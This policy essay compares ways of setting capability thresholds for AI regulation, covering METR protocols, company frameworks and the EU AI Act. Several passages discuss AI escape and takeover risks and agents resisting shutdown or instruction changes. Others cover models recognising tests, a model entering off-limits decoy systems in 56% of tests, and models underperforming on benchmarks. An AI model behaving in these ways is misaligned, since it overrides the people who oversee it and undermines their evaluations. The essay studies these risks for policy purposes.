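Drug development could use AI without relying on a general, long-range agent. One system proposes molecules, another predicts which are toxic, and a third drafts the clinical trial plan. People choose what goes forward at each stage. The project takes years and draws on many fields, but each system finishes its job in hours and pursues no goal beyond it. If most valuable work can be done like this, then usefulness and danger don't have to rise together, and a regulator could discourage long-range agents without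 losing much economic value.

Aguirre cites Drexler's model and recommends systems of this kind, in which people can follow what the parts are doing. Keeping people between the systems is difficult, because a company in a hurry could replace them with a program that passes each result to the next system. The whole collection would then pursue a goal for years. Osogami would count the actions of all the systems together for this reason, but has no solution for agents that cooperate by accident. A regulator using a horizon threshold should therefore test the combined system, because each part could have a horizon of a few hours while the whole completed work that would take a person months.

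The efficiency of broad training also favors general models. If one general model is better than a set of specialists at most of their jobs, companies that stick to specialists will lose customers. Drexler's case shows that much useful work doesn't require general agents, but a competitive market may still adopt them.

Bengio and Cohen, who both signed the 2024 call for a ban, have since worked with colleagues to propose another alternative, called Scientist AI, which would be broadly knowledgeable but would not act. One part would generate theories to explain its data. Another would use those theories to estimate probabilities, such as how likely a compound is to cure a disease. To discourage predictions that influence events, the system could answer as if it did not exist. For example, it would forecast an election as if nobody would read the forecast.

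Such a system could help scientists design experiments. It could also act as a guardrail for agents by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that probability was too high. As a research plan, this is a serious challenge to the idea that usefulness requires agency. But it covers knowledge and advice better than delegated work. A customer who wanted a database moved would get very good instructions but would still need someone to carry them out.

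A system that only answers questions may be easy to turn into an agent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could do this with Scientist AI by asking what to do to achieve a goal, carrying out the answer, reporting what happened and asking again. A simple program could run that loop. They would rely on technical guardrails, security and law to prevent this. A horizon test might measure a very short horizon when the system only answers questions and a long one when it runs inside the loop. A regulator worried about theft or misuse would have to use the longer figure.

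### Task horizon and planning horizon

All of this concerns how far ahead an agent's goals reach. Task horizon is easy to confuse with this, but it measures how long a task takes a human. Bengio and colleagues cite evaluations in which Claude matched good programmers on tasks of a few hours but fell behind on longer ones. They treat this as evidence about how far ahead models can plan, then argue that longer-term planning would make AI particularly dangerous.

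An agent's planning horizon is the period over which future results affect its choice of action. In reinforcement learning, developers often control it with a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. Training then favours actions that maximise

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

where $r_k$ is the reward *k* steps from now. With a γ of 0.9, a reward 50 steps away counts for only 0.5% of its full value. With a γ of 0.99, it counts for about 61%.

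Suppose one company builds an agent to rewrite an old payroll system, a job that would take an expert 160 hours. The parts depend on each other, so the work is hard to divide. A reviewer scores every edit at once by how well it fits the finished design, and γ is 0.9. To score well, the agent has to understand the whole system. But if each edit takes ten seconds, a reward eight minutes away counts for almost nothing, so the agent has very little to gain from making sure that it still controls the project tomorrow. (It could still gain by fooling the reviewer now.)

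Another company builds an agent to keep subscribers from cancelling. The agent sends each subscriber one message a week, which would take a person five minutes to write. Training rewards the agent if the subscriber is still paying after a year, with a discount factor γ of 0.99 per week.

| | Payroll agent | Subscription agent |
|---|---|---|
| Human time for the whole task | 160 hours | 4 hours 20 minutes per subscriber |
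| Value of a delayed reward | 0.5% after eight minutes | 59% after a year |
| Eight-hour horizon threshold | Crossed | Not crossed |
| Gain from protecting future rewards | Almost none | Considerable |

The threshold applies to the payroll agent but not the subscription agent, although only the subscription agent has a long-range goal. The subscription agent may be too limited to do much harm, but it has more reason than the payroll agent to stop a manager from changing its instructions in March if the change would mean fewer subscribers in December.

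Cohen has proposed an agent that takes this separation further. In the design described to the Center for AI Policy, the agent works with a person in a sealed room, and its only objective is the reward it receives before the door opens. When the person presses the button to leave, the agent's episode ends before the door opens. The agent might understand how its advice will change the world, but nothing that happens outside can affect its reward. Such an agent could be extremely intelligent and still have no reason to take over. However, it would be inconvenient for any business that needs an agent to deal with customers or suppliers all day.

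Training an agent with a short planning horizon does not guarantee that it will lack long-range goals, because agents can learn goals that their developers did not intend, as the agent in the coin game did. The payroll agent also has most of the skills that a long-range planner would need, and a customer could use those skills to pursue a long-range goal. Task horizon is therefore reasonable evidence that an agent can carry out a long plan, but poor evidence that it has a motive to do so. A regulator could look for the motive separately by asking developers for the maximum delay they allow between action and reward in training.

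### When slowing useful agents is the purpose

If the argument survives these replies, usefulness and danger have a common cause. Customers pay for agents that can work in many fields, overcome obstacles and carry on for a long time without help, and an agent would need the same abilities to escape human control. The critic would be right that a horizon threshold slows down useful AI, but this would no longer be an objection to the threshold. Osogami writes that usefulness and risk "often scale together", and that the proposal is intended to slow the growth of autonomy.

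But the argument supports a much higher threshold than eight hours. Cohen and colleagues are concerned with agents that plan far better than people, and an agent with little chance of escaping control gains nothing by trying. METR judged horizons below 20 hours too short for the dangers it considered. A lower threshold would slow useful agents without preventing a takeover, so it would need some other justification, such as giving regulators time to prepare.

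The argument also counts against the mildest response to a model reaching a threshold, which is to order more tests. If capable agents can recognise tests and pass them, more testing will not reveal whether a model would escape. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose a ban, which makes mistakes far more serious. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that a ban would certainly stop some agents that would have been harmless, and that governments should relax it once researchers can identify them.

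## Thresholds tied to differentially dangerous abilities

Thresholds can apply only to differentially dangerous abilities, meaning those that add much more to possible harm than to legitimate use or defence. An agent could then get better at accounting or database repair without crossing any threshold. The developer's extra duties would begin only when the agent could, say, help a novice make a biological weapon. To prevent a few kinds of harm, a ban on capable agents would deprive customers of everything they could do with them.

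### Slowing some technologies and not others

The idea is older than AI companies' policies. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) proposes delaying technologies that increase a risk and bringing forward those that reduce it, such as defences and safer substitutes. Its model is climate policy, where low-emission technologies do more good the earlier they arrive. Similarly, a funder worried about engineered viruses might pay for vaccines and air filters before research that makes viruses easier to modify, so that the research can do less harm.

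In *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, a short summary of the paper, Sandbrink and colleagues credit the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the idea of differential technology development. They renamed the idea for the journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024). It works only if someone can foresee what a technology will do and change when it arrives, which Sandbrink and colleagues think is sometimes possible. A capability threshold is one way to change the timing, because it delays the dangerous ability until safeguards are in place while other progress continues.

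Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, apply similar reasoning to AI. Nearly every attempt to stop harmful uses of AI also hinders good ones, and they call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. To judge a restriction, they multiply two ratios:

$$\frac{\text{harm prevented}}{\text{benefit lost}} = \frac{\text{harm from misuse}}{\text{value of use}} \times \frac{\text{share of harm stopped}}{\text{share of value lost}}$$

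The first factor on the right is the value ratio, which describes the ability. The second is the targetedness ratio, which describes the restriction. (Their text defines the targetedness ratio the other way up, but their formula needs it this way.)

Suppose biologists do work worth $500 million a year with a model, and the expected harm from misuse is $1 billion. The value ratio is 2. A filter that stops 80% of the harm and 5% of the legitimate work has a targetedness ratio of 16, so the harm it prevents is 32 times the benefit it destroys. Withdrawing the model stops all the harm and all the work, so its targetedness ratio is 1 and the harm it prevents is only twice the benefit it destroys. Both options are better than doing nothing, but the filter preserves $475 million of the biologists' work.

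Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer later measures, such as catching criminals or strengthening defences, to restricting abilities, because one can infer little about a user's purpose from the ability alone. A question about how to break into a network could come from a thief or from the staff who protect it. They would restrict abilities when later measures are too weak, the possible harm is large and a targeted restriction exists. They cite nuclear weapons as a case where later measures are weak. Defending against them is so difficult that governments try to stop most countries from acquiring them.

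### Comparing added harm with added benefit

For a threshold, the same comparison can be written with defence as a separate term:

$$A - D > kU$$

*A* is the harm that attackers add by using the ability, *D* is the harm that defenders prevent by using it, and *U* is the value of its other legitimate uses. All three are changes from a world in which people have only existing tools. The constant *k* sets how lopsided the comparison must be, and should be above 1 if the ability has to add much more harm than benefit. The figures below are invented, in millions of dollars a year:

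| | Help with biological weapons | Finding software flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Added harm from attackers (*A*) | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Harm that defenders prevent (*D*) | 50 | 7,000 |
| Other legitimate value (*U*) | 150 | 2,000 |
| (*A* − *D*) / *U* | 6.3 | 0.5 |

If *k* is 2, help with biological weapons meets the criterion and finding software flaws does not, although attackers do eight times as much harm with the second ability. But if companies are slow to repair their software, so that defenders prevent only $3 billion of harm, the ratio for software flaws rises to 2.5 and that ability meets the criterion too, even though the model has not changed.

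The biological figure is even less certain. It could come from a 0.1% yearly chance of an attack that does a trillion dollars of damage. If the true chance is 0.01%, the ratio falls to 0.33 and the ability no longer qualifies. Nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented attack to within a factor of ten, so the formula is more useful for identifying disagreements than for resolving them.

The criterion also has to apply to an ability rather than a whole product. Anderljung and Hazell describe how in 2021 two researchers took MegaSyn, a program for designing drugs, and made it seek out toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Running on a 2015 laptop, it listed over 40,000 within hours, some predicted to be more toxic than known chemical weapons. Drug design is so valuable that the program as a whole might not meet the criterion, but a search for the most toxic molecules probably would.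 Anderljung and Hazell think harm this severe deserves a serious effort to prevent it, even where the benefits are larger overall. A general trigger would have missed MegaSyn, because a program that only designs molecules can't do any of METR's software tasks.

### What companies have written down

The comparison is clearest in METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are behind the leading ones. The template puts low-effort screening tests before its thresholds for particular hazards. Before training a more capable model or releasing one broadly, the developer studies whether it could have catastrophic effects on cybersecurity "disproportionate to its potential to improve cybersecurity" or to society's existing defences. If so, the developer considers better protection against theft, safeguards in the model, or access for verified users only.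 METR leaves the exact level blank, so each developer has to decide what counts as disproportionate.

Neither the template nor Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds include such a comparison for chemical and biological weapons. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July has one threshold for known weapons and another for new ones. OpenAI's "High" threshold, quoted in the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, covers known threats.

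| | Who gets the help | What they could then do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Make or obtain a weapon that could do catastrophic damage, and use it | No stated baseline |
| Anthropic, new weapons | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes | Develop and use a weapon with effects at least comparable to COVID-19, without a world-leading specialist | The best AI models of 2023 |
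| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat | The tools available in 2021 |

The threshold for new weapons has changed a good deal. In March 2025, Anthropic set a similar threshold at substantial help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. A model could meet it just by making every scientist in the programme faster at routine work, which drug companies also pay for. Since May 2026, the threshold has been whether a model can replace one of the few hundred specialists whose scarcity is the main barrier to developing such weapons, which is harder to confuse with ordinary usefulness.

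OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) mentions the benefits of biological ability, "discoveries and cures", but only in describing the category. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to severe risks, but by August the company was rewriting it, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Google DeepMind's cyber threshold comes a little closer to the criterion. It depends on the additional harm to expect, as Anterola and colleagues noted, but that covers only the harm side of the comparison.

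Leaving benefits out may be reasonable for weapons. Hardly anyone has a legitimate need to make one, so *U* is close to zero, and the companies in effect made the comparison when they chose which abilities to list. Anthropic also weighs benefits later, in the risk reports it publishes every three to six months, where it has to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks.

### Four abilities and their useful twins

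A dangerous ability's useful twin is the legitimate ability that most resembles it. If no test can distinguish them, useful progress will trigger a targeted threshold just as it triggers a horizon threshold.

#### Helping a novice with biological weapons

The useful counterpart to the dangerous ability is teaching biology and helping people when their experiments go wrong. METR suggests a trial in which people without expertise attempt safe laboratory tasks that require similar skills, some with the model and some without. Suppose 5 of 100 people succeed with a search engine and 25 of 100 succeed with the model. The model clearly helps, but a student or technician might want help with the same tasks. The trial therefore measures the useful ability, and the evaluator has to infer the dangerous one.

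A second trial could come closer to separating them. The developer would block weapons-related requests and check whether novices still did as well at ordinary laboratory work. If they did, the restriction would do little to hinder legitimate users. But neither trial would show whether a novice could complete a whole weapons project. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* acknowledges that the company's assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would get from knowledge to a weapon.

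The baseline matters as much as the tasks. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, reports that companies often ask whether a test shows any risk beyond what a web search already allows (Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*). Suppose each new model raises novices' success rate by three percentage points over the last one. After seven models the rate is up by 21 points, but a developer who compares each model only with its predecessor will never find one that crosses a ten-point threshold. OpenAI avoids this by using a fixed baseline of 2021. But once similar models are freely available, holding one back prevents little harm, however far it is above the 2021 baseline.

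#### Finding software vulnerabilities

The dangerous ability to find software flaws is almost the same as the useful one, because whoever finds a flaw can either exploit it or repair it. A test that counts flaws found therefore can't separate attack from defence. An evaluator could instead compare how often a model produces a working attack with how often it produces a correct repair, and how long each takes. The outcome also depends on how quickly people act. If attackers can use a flaw within a day and hospitals take a month to install the repair, a model that is equally good at both will give attackers the advantage for most of that month. Anderljung and Hazell raise the more hopeful possibility that defenders with enough effort could eventually remove nearly every flaw.

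OpenAI's "Critical" cyber threshold is based on a model's ability to attack, without weighing that against its value for defence. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. On August 7 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for its unreleased Astra model, and it paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that by September 1 OpenAI had concluded that the model was over the threshold. Two days later OpenAI released it as GPT-6 Astra with stronger protections.

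OpenAI instead considered defenders in its response to the threshold. It gave advanced cyber functions first to a small group of testers and planned wider access through a programme for defenders, according to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level*. In tests of attempts to bypass its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

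A targetedness ratio compares that refusal rate with the share of legitimate security work that the same safeguards block. If they block 5% of legitimate work, the ratio is about 18. If they block 30%, it is about three. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges the limits will stop some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses in their own systems.

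A threshold can also be too narrow. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI's High cyber threshold requires automation, even though a model might greatly help human attackers long before it automated their work. An attacker who still chose the targets but used a model to work 20 times faster would be a serious danger, and the threshold might not apply to that model.

#### Acquiring resources while resisting shutdown

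Businesses want agents that can rent computers, manage a budget and get a service running again after a crash. An agent that escaped its operators would need these skills too. The two kinds of agent differ in what they do when someone with authority tells them to stop, and resisting that order has practically no legitimate use. An evaluator could give an agent a budget and a long job, withdraw permission halfway through, and see whether it stops spending.

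This test measures what an agent tends to do, which can differ from what it can do. The National CIO Review reports that when OpenAI gave its models difficult tasks and placed off-limits decoy systems within reach, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to enter them in 56% of tests. Astra, the more capable model, stayed within its task. A threshold based on ability alone would have rated Astra the more dangerous of the two. But the result would be less reassuring if Astra had recognised the decoys, a weakness Cohen and colleagues expect in such tests. Evading oversight in general also has almost no legitimate use outside safety research, but a model that was good at it might evade the test as well.

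Companies have become less willing to require strong safeguards for AI that can replicate autonomously. In 2024 Anthropic decided that reaching its threshold for autonomous replication did not justify stronger safeguards, and replaced the threshold with a checkpoint that prompts further tests and quicker preparation. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists autonomous replication as a subject for research and sets no threshold for it. Painter now worries more about AI that automates AI research, because such AI would make it hard to rule out any other danger.

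#### Persuasion

A model that can persuade people can teach, sell or encourage someone to take their medicine, but it can also defraud people. Anderljung and Hazell use the example of spear phishing, in which a criminal writes a message tailored to one person to extract secrets. The message may look like a marketing email, so a filter strict enough to stop spear phishing would often stop marketing emails too.

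A randomised trial could compare how far a model moves people toward true claims and toward false ones. If it shifted belief in true claims by ten percentage points and in false claims by two, it would be persuasive mostly because it had good arguments, which is what a teacher wants. Equal shifts would be more worrying. Evaluators could also tell half the participants that they were talking to an AI system and what it was trying to achieve. This disclosure should reduce the effect of good teaching less than that of fraud. A trial on factual claims would be weak evidence about what a chatbot could do after slowly gaining someone's trust over months.

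OpenAI dropped its persuasion threshold and now handles the risk through other means, including limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Anthropic's current list of thresholds doesn't include persuasion either. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical review, accepts that society has to deal with much of the problem but argues that this doesn't excuse OpenAI. OpenAI's old Critical level described content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their interests, and limits on campaigning would do little against that. The objection has merit in this extreme case. For ordinary persuasion, though, the useful and dangerous abilities are so similar that rules about conduct are probably better targeted than a threshold on ability.

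### A separate test for every danger

Supporters mainly argue that a targeted threshold imposes little burden until the danger is real. Painter points out that people who think dangerous abilities are far off, or imaginary, have no reason to object, because if they are right, no model will cross the threshold. This reasoning doesn't apply to a horizon threshold, which a harmless model can also cross.

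But each threshold needs its own evidence, and Painter says companies regularly ask which tests to use for each one. Even good tests can together produce many false alarms. In the earlier example of 20 models, a targeted test flagged three of the 18 harmless ones. If a regulator ran five such tests for five different dangers, and their errors were independent, about 11 of the 18 would fail at least one. The horizon trigger flagged 15, so the targeted tests would lose most of their advantage over it.

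The number overstates the burden of false alarms, because their consequences differ by test. A model that fails only the cyber test needs only cyber safeguards, so biologists can go on using it as before. Errors are also likely to overlap, in which case fewer harmless models would fail at least one test. The safeguards can still add substantial computing overhead, which Constantin puts at about 20% for OpenAI's new monitoring.

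It is also becoming harder to build tests that show a model is safe. Until recently, a developer could do this by giving the model harder and harder tasks until it failed. Painter expects this method to stop working for almost every danger as models improve, and suggests basing some thresholds on how people use models or on reports of incidents. Usage data could give an early warning, but a threshold based on incidents would be crossed only after someone had been harmed.

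### Who has access, and how strong defences are

An ability that is differentially dangerous when anyone can use it can be beneficial when only defenders can. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that whether people can use an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards. If so, testing the model alone can't establish how much harm it will add.

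Supporters can reply that the threshold only has to start the process, and that the developer can consider who has access when choosing safeguards. In 2024, Anthropic planned a system of access levels that would relax safeguards for partners according to how trustworthy they were and how beneficial their work was (Anthropic, 2026). A vaccine laboratory, for example, could get help that was unavailable to the public. With such a system, crossing a threshold would restrict legitimate users much less, as long as the vetting is quick and doesn't exclude small organisations. Access rules don't help if someone steals the model, so the companies combine them with protection against theft.

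A threshold can also specify the circumstances in which a model is used. One of Anthropic's applies to AI systems that are heavily relied on, have extensive access to sensitive assets, and are capable enough that serious sabotage is plausible. The same model could be over this threshold inside an AI company and under it on a customer's laptop. Defences are harder to include because they can change without the developer doing anything. A threshold for finding software flaws might be right this year but too strict once most organisations install fixes within a day, so someone would have to keep reviewing it.

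### Dangers that nobody has listed

Dangers missing from the list are still the most serious problem for targeted thresholds. Anderljung and Hazell accept that developers can't foresee all the uses of large models, including harmful ones, and they want society to keep monitoring models after release. Companies have also changed which dangers they list: Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in 2024, a year after its first policy, and OpenAI removed persuasion. Either list might be better now, but a model that arrived before the relevant threshold was added would have faced no extra duties for that danger.

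*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that biological, chemical and cyber misuse is relatively low-stakes for models that customers can reach only through a developer's servers, because small-scale misuse will probably come first and the developer can then withdraw the model. This argument is fairly convincing for fraud, where thousands of small attempts leave a trail. It is less convincing for a biological weapon, since the first successful attack could be catastrophic, and it fails for models that anyone can download, because nobody can withdraw them.

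Before release, developers could also ask specialists in many fields to look for unlisted harmful uses of each new model. This would be too expensive to repeat for every minor update, so developers would need a rule for when to do it. The natural rule is to search whenever a model becomes much more capable in general, which would again make general capability the trigger.

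## A general trigger with a cheap first response

A general trigger is much easier to defend if crossing it leads first to closer testing rather than a halt. A doctor who sees something odd on a routine scan orders a second scan, not an operation, so it matters less that most of the people called back are healthy. Similarly, a horizon threshold could select models for closer testing, and a developer would restrict only those that failed the tests or that nobody could clear.

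### METR's 2024 protocol

METR proposed a version of this approach in March 2024, a year before Kwa and colleagues introduced the time horizon. Its example protocol was for developers who wanted to know whether a model could carry out a substantial harmful project without human help. The model would not need harmful goals of its own, because someone who stole it could supply them. METR also wanted developers to be able to afford repeated tests, so it aimed for each evaluation to take less than a month and cost less than $2 million. A company that ran ten a year would spend at most $20 million.

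METR sorted its tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person. Tasks at level *L* take between 4^*L* and 4^(*L*+1) minutes, so each level is four times as long as the one below. One of METR's sample agents has these success rates:

| Level | Human time | Example task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1–4 min | Answer a very quick research question | 100% |
| 1 | 4–15 min | Fix a small bug | 94% |
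| 2 | 15–60 min | Repair a Linux server | 80% |
| 3 | 1–4 h | Make a phishing site with a plausible address, login page and email | 50% |
| 4 | 4–16 h | Reproduce a machine learning paper | 10% |
| 5 | 16–64 h | Find duplicate payments across currencies and time zones | 0% |
| 6 | 64–256 h | Find a flaw in a network, write a worm and build a botnet | 0% |

To score an agent, the evaluator averages its runs on each task, then averages the tasks in each level, and adds up the levels:

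$$L = 1 + 0.94 + 0.80 + 0.50 + 0.10 + 0 + 0 = 3.34$$

The total converts to a horizon in hours:

$$H = \frac{4^L}{60} = \frac{4^{3.34}}{60} \approx 1.7$$

This works because an agent that completes every task in levels 0 to 2 and none above has a total of 3, and 4³ is 64 minutes, the boundary between levels 2 and 3. Each extra half level doubles the horizon, so if the sample agent's success rate on day-long tasks rose from 10% to 60%, its horizon would rise from 1.7 hours to 3.4.

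Very different agents can get similar scores. Another of METR's samples succeeds on only 70% of the tasks in level 1, but on 20% of the month-long tasks in level 6. Its score is 2.8 hours, which badly understates an agent that sometimes finishes a month's work. METR tells evaluators to treat such a profile as a red flag and assume the score is misleading. The score also doesn't reflect what the tasks are for. Level 3 includes both the phishing site and a puzzle that involves working out an unknown mathematical function, and an agent gets the same credit for either.

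#### Why METR tested general autonomy first

METR knew the protocol would miss some dangerous models, such as one that was extraordinarily persuasive but bad with computers. METR wanted other tests for those models, but it put general autonomy first because it expected the first dangerous autonomous models to be good at most computer work.

The protocol's scoring depends on the related argument that an agent is unlikely to manage a long harmful project if it often fails at ordinary work, even if it is brilliant at parts of the project. To gather resources and become hard to shut down, an agent would have to complete dozens of routine jobs in a row, such as renting a server or setting up an account. If there are 24 jobs and one failure ends the attempt, an agent that succeeds at each job 90% of the time completes all 24 only 8% of the time. At 99% per job, it completes them all 79% of the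 time. The argument is weaker if the agent can retry failed jobs, and it doesn't apply to harms that need only one success in many attempts, which METR said its tasks mostly left out.

#### What to do when a model crosses

METR described how a developer could choose precautions based on a model's score, but proposed only one level itself, a score of one hour. METR thought a developer would be unlikely to run more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe by keeping, using or releasing a model that scored below one hour, or by training a successor with up to four times the effective compute. Leading agents passed that level during 2025. If a developer can't be 95% confident that a model is below its threshold, then under the protocol the developer must either repeat the tasks until it can be, or treat the model as above the threshold.

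Because the test was so uncertain, METR advised developers to set their first thresholds very low. Low thresholds produce false alarms, so METR also advised a mild response. When a model crossed a threshold, the developer would often do best to pause and build better, more targeted tests rather than spend heavily on preventing risks that might not exist. Anthropic's later checkpoint, at two to eight hours of software work, was such a general trigger.

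A pause is still a burden. METR considered a month a reasonable delay for a release or a larger training run, but building new tests could take much longer than running old ones. "Cheap" here means less burdensome than strong safeguards or a ban.

METR chose to measure tasks in human time partly because people can measure it fairly objectively, and partly because longer tasks should be harder for any agent whose main problem is making mistakes. But it also wrote that human hours are "not a great metric" of how hard a task is for a model, or of the abilities that create risk. It hoped to replace the single score with separate ones for abilities such as social engineering and software development. This weakness would be a serious problem if crossing the threshold led straight to a ban, but it matters less if the only result is better testing.

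### A general threshold that switches on hazard tests

METR's template for developers behind the frontier goes further and specifies the better tests in advance. A developer that adopts it starts with cheap measures and stays with them as long as three things are true:

- Its models score below a general capability threshold on every benchmark in a list covering factual questions, mathematics and programming.
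- They also score below separate thresholds on quick tests related to weapons, cyberattacks and AI research.
- Nobody has specially trained them on chemical or biological data.

METR does not specify the threshold scores, but suggests setting the general ones below the scores of the best models of early 2024. Exceeding any one threshold triggers the second tier. With several benchmarks, this makes false alarms more likely, but a false alarm only starts a more careful evaluation.

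In the second tier, the developer looks for tasks that a model would need to be able to do before it could be dangerous, and tries to show that the model can't do them. The developer has to try as hard to get the model to do these tasks as a malicious user with full access might, for instance by training it further on harmful tasks, giving it tools, or setting several copies to work together. If the model still fails, the developer can rule out the dangerous ability. If it succeeds, the developer must put the required safeguards in place, or halt development and deployment until it has.

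Suppose a company builds a customer service model that unexpectedly exceeds the threshold score for programming. The company must then test it for all three hazards. The model can't correct a flawed laboratory procedure, even after extra training, and it fails basic machine learning tasks, so the company can rule out help with weapons and automated AI research. But the model does find real software flaws. The company studies whether this ability would do disproportionate harm, and perhaps gives only verified users access to the model's security functions, a restriction its ordinary customers would hardly notice.

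Under the template, the general trigger never restricts a model by itself, but it starts a process that can end in a halt. Once a model crosses the threshold, the developer has to produce evidence that the model is safe, and "we don't know" counts against it. The developer also has to repeat the evaluation every six months, and for any model trained with four times as much effective compute as the last one it evaluated. If it can't confirm within four weeks that its security matches the model's abilities, it has to stop frontier development. An outside organisation reviews the results and audits the company every year.

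### The EU AI Act

European law has a similar sequence. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the law regulates AI systems by the risks they pose, but general-purpose models by their capabilities. Under the version of the European Commission's *Article 51* in force since July 2026, a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". The presumption based on 10²⁵ training operations still applies, but the Commission must update that figure when technology makes it outdated.

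The European Commission's *Recital 111*, which gives the reasoning behind the rule, defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The definition doesn't mention weapons, cyberattacks or any other particular harm. It is also relative, so on a literal reading a model could drop out of the category because competitors had overtaken it, even though it could still do as much damage.

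The Commission can also designate a model below the compute figure. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*, a law firm's copy of the relevant annex, lists seven criteria for it to consider. One covers benchmarks, how many tasks the model can do without extra training, how well it learns new ones, and how autonomous it is. A task horizon would fit under this criterion. Another is the model's reach, and the Commission presumes a high impact on the European market once at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access to the model. Reach matters because a fault in a model that 10,000 companies rely on can do more damage than the same fault in one that nobody uses, but this criterion is also a strong example for critics who suspect that general triggers detect usefulness.

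Classification triggers requirements much milder than a ban. *Article 55* requires the developer to test the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, and to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattack. Specific dangers are considered at this stage. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that developers of the most advanced models must address cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights. Unlike METR's protocol, the Act requires some protection even if the model hasn't failed a test. Every classified model needs adequate cybersecurity, so even after a false alarm the developer must do more than run tests.

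Under *Article 52* of the Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, but can argue in the same notice that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. For example, the developer of a very large translation model might show that the model can't plan, write code or answer questions about biology. If the Commission isn't convinced, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

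Restrictions come later. *Article 92* allows the European Commission to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, with access that can extend to source code. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, *Article 93* allows the Commission to ask the developer to mitigate the risk and, where necessary, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before requesting any of these measures, the Commission may open a dialogue with the developer and make the developer's commitments legally binding.

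#### How the Act is working in 2026

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that these powers took effect only on August 2, along with fines of up to 3% of a company's global turnover or €15 million. The Commission had adopted procedural rules for its evaluations on July 20, according to the law firm Sorainen. On August 24 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about their Article 55 duties.

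By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about recent safety incidents, including how many had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. So far the Commission has mostly responded to the most capable models by asking questions, which is what supporters of an undemanding first response would want. It is less clear whether the Commission can follow up with its own tests. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

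The EU may also replace compute with a measure of ability. Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025) propose combining scores on general benchmarks into one number, in a study that the Commission's research centre published in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. They weight the scores using principal components analysis, which finds the combinations of scores that best capture the differences between models. Regulators would pick a reference model to set the threshold and would revise the method every six months. The EU's rule would then be a capability threshold in the strict sense, and a very general one. It would also give companies a reason to make their models underperform on the benchmarks, and Hobbhahn and colleagues want safeguards against this.

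### What two stages save

In the earlier case of 20 models, a horizon trigger flags the two dangerous models and 15 harmless ones. Suppose a round of hazard tests costs one unit, and restricting a model costs 20 units in lost sales and delayed work. If the regulator restricts all 17 flagged models, the cost is 340 units.

Suppose the regulator tests them first, which costs 17 units. The two dangerous models and three harmless ones fail, and restricting those five costs another 100. The total is 117, about a third as much, and 12 harmless models stay on the market without restrictions.

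That assumes the tests catch both dangerous models. If they miss one, the regulator restricts only four, and the cost of tests and restrictions falls to 97, but the public bears whatever harm the missed model does. Call the expected harm from one unrestricted dangerous model *X*, and assume that restrictions prevent all of it:

| | Restrict nothing | Test, then restrict | Restrict all 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
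| Tests | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| Restrictions | 0 | 80 | 340 |
| Harm | 2*X* | *X* | 0 |
| Total | 2*X* | 97 + *X* | 340 |

When *X* is between 97 and 243 units, the two-stage approach of testing first is better than either restricting everything or doing nothing, even if the test misses half of the dangerous models. Restricting everything is better only above that range, and doing nothing is better only below it.

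Much of the dispute about general triggers is therefore about *X*. A critic who thinks the dangers are mostly imaginary will put *X* below 97 and see little point in either stage. Cohen and colleagues, who are worried about human extinction, would put it far above 243. The compromise appeals to people who think a missed model would be bad but not ruinous, or that the tests will seldom miss one.

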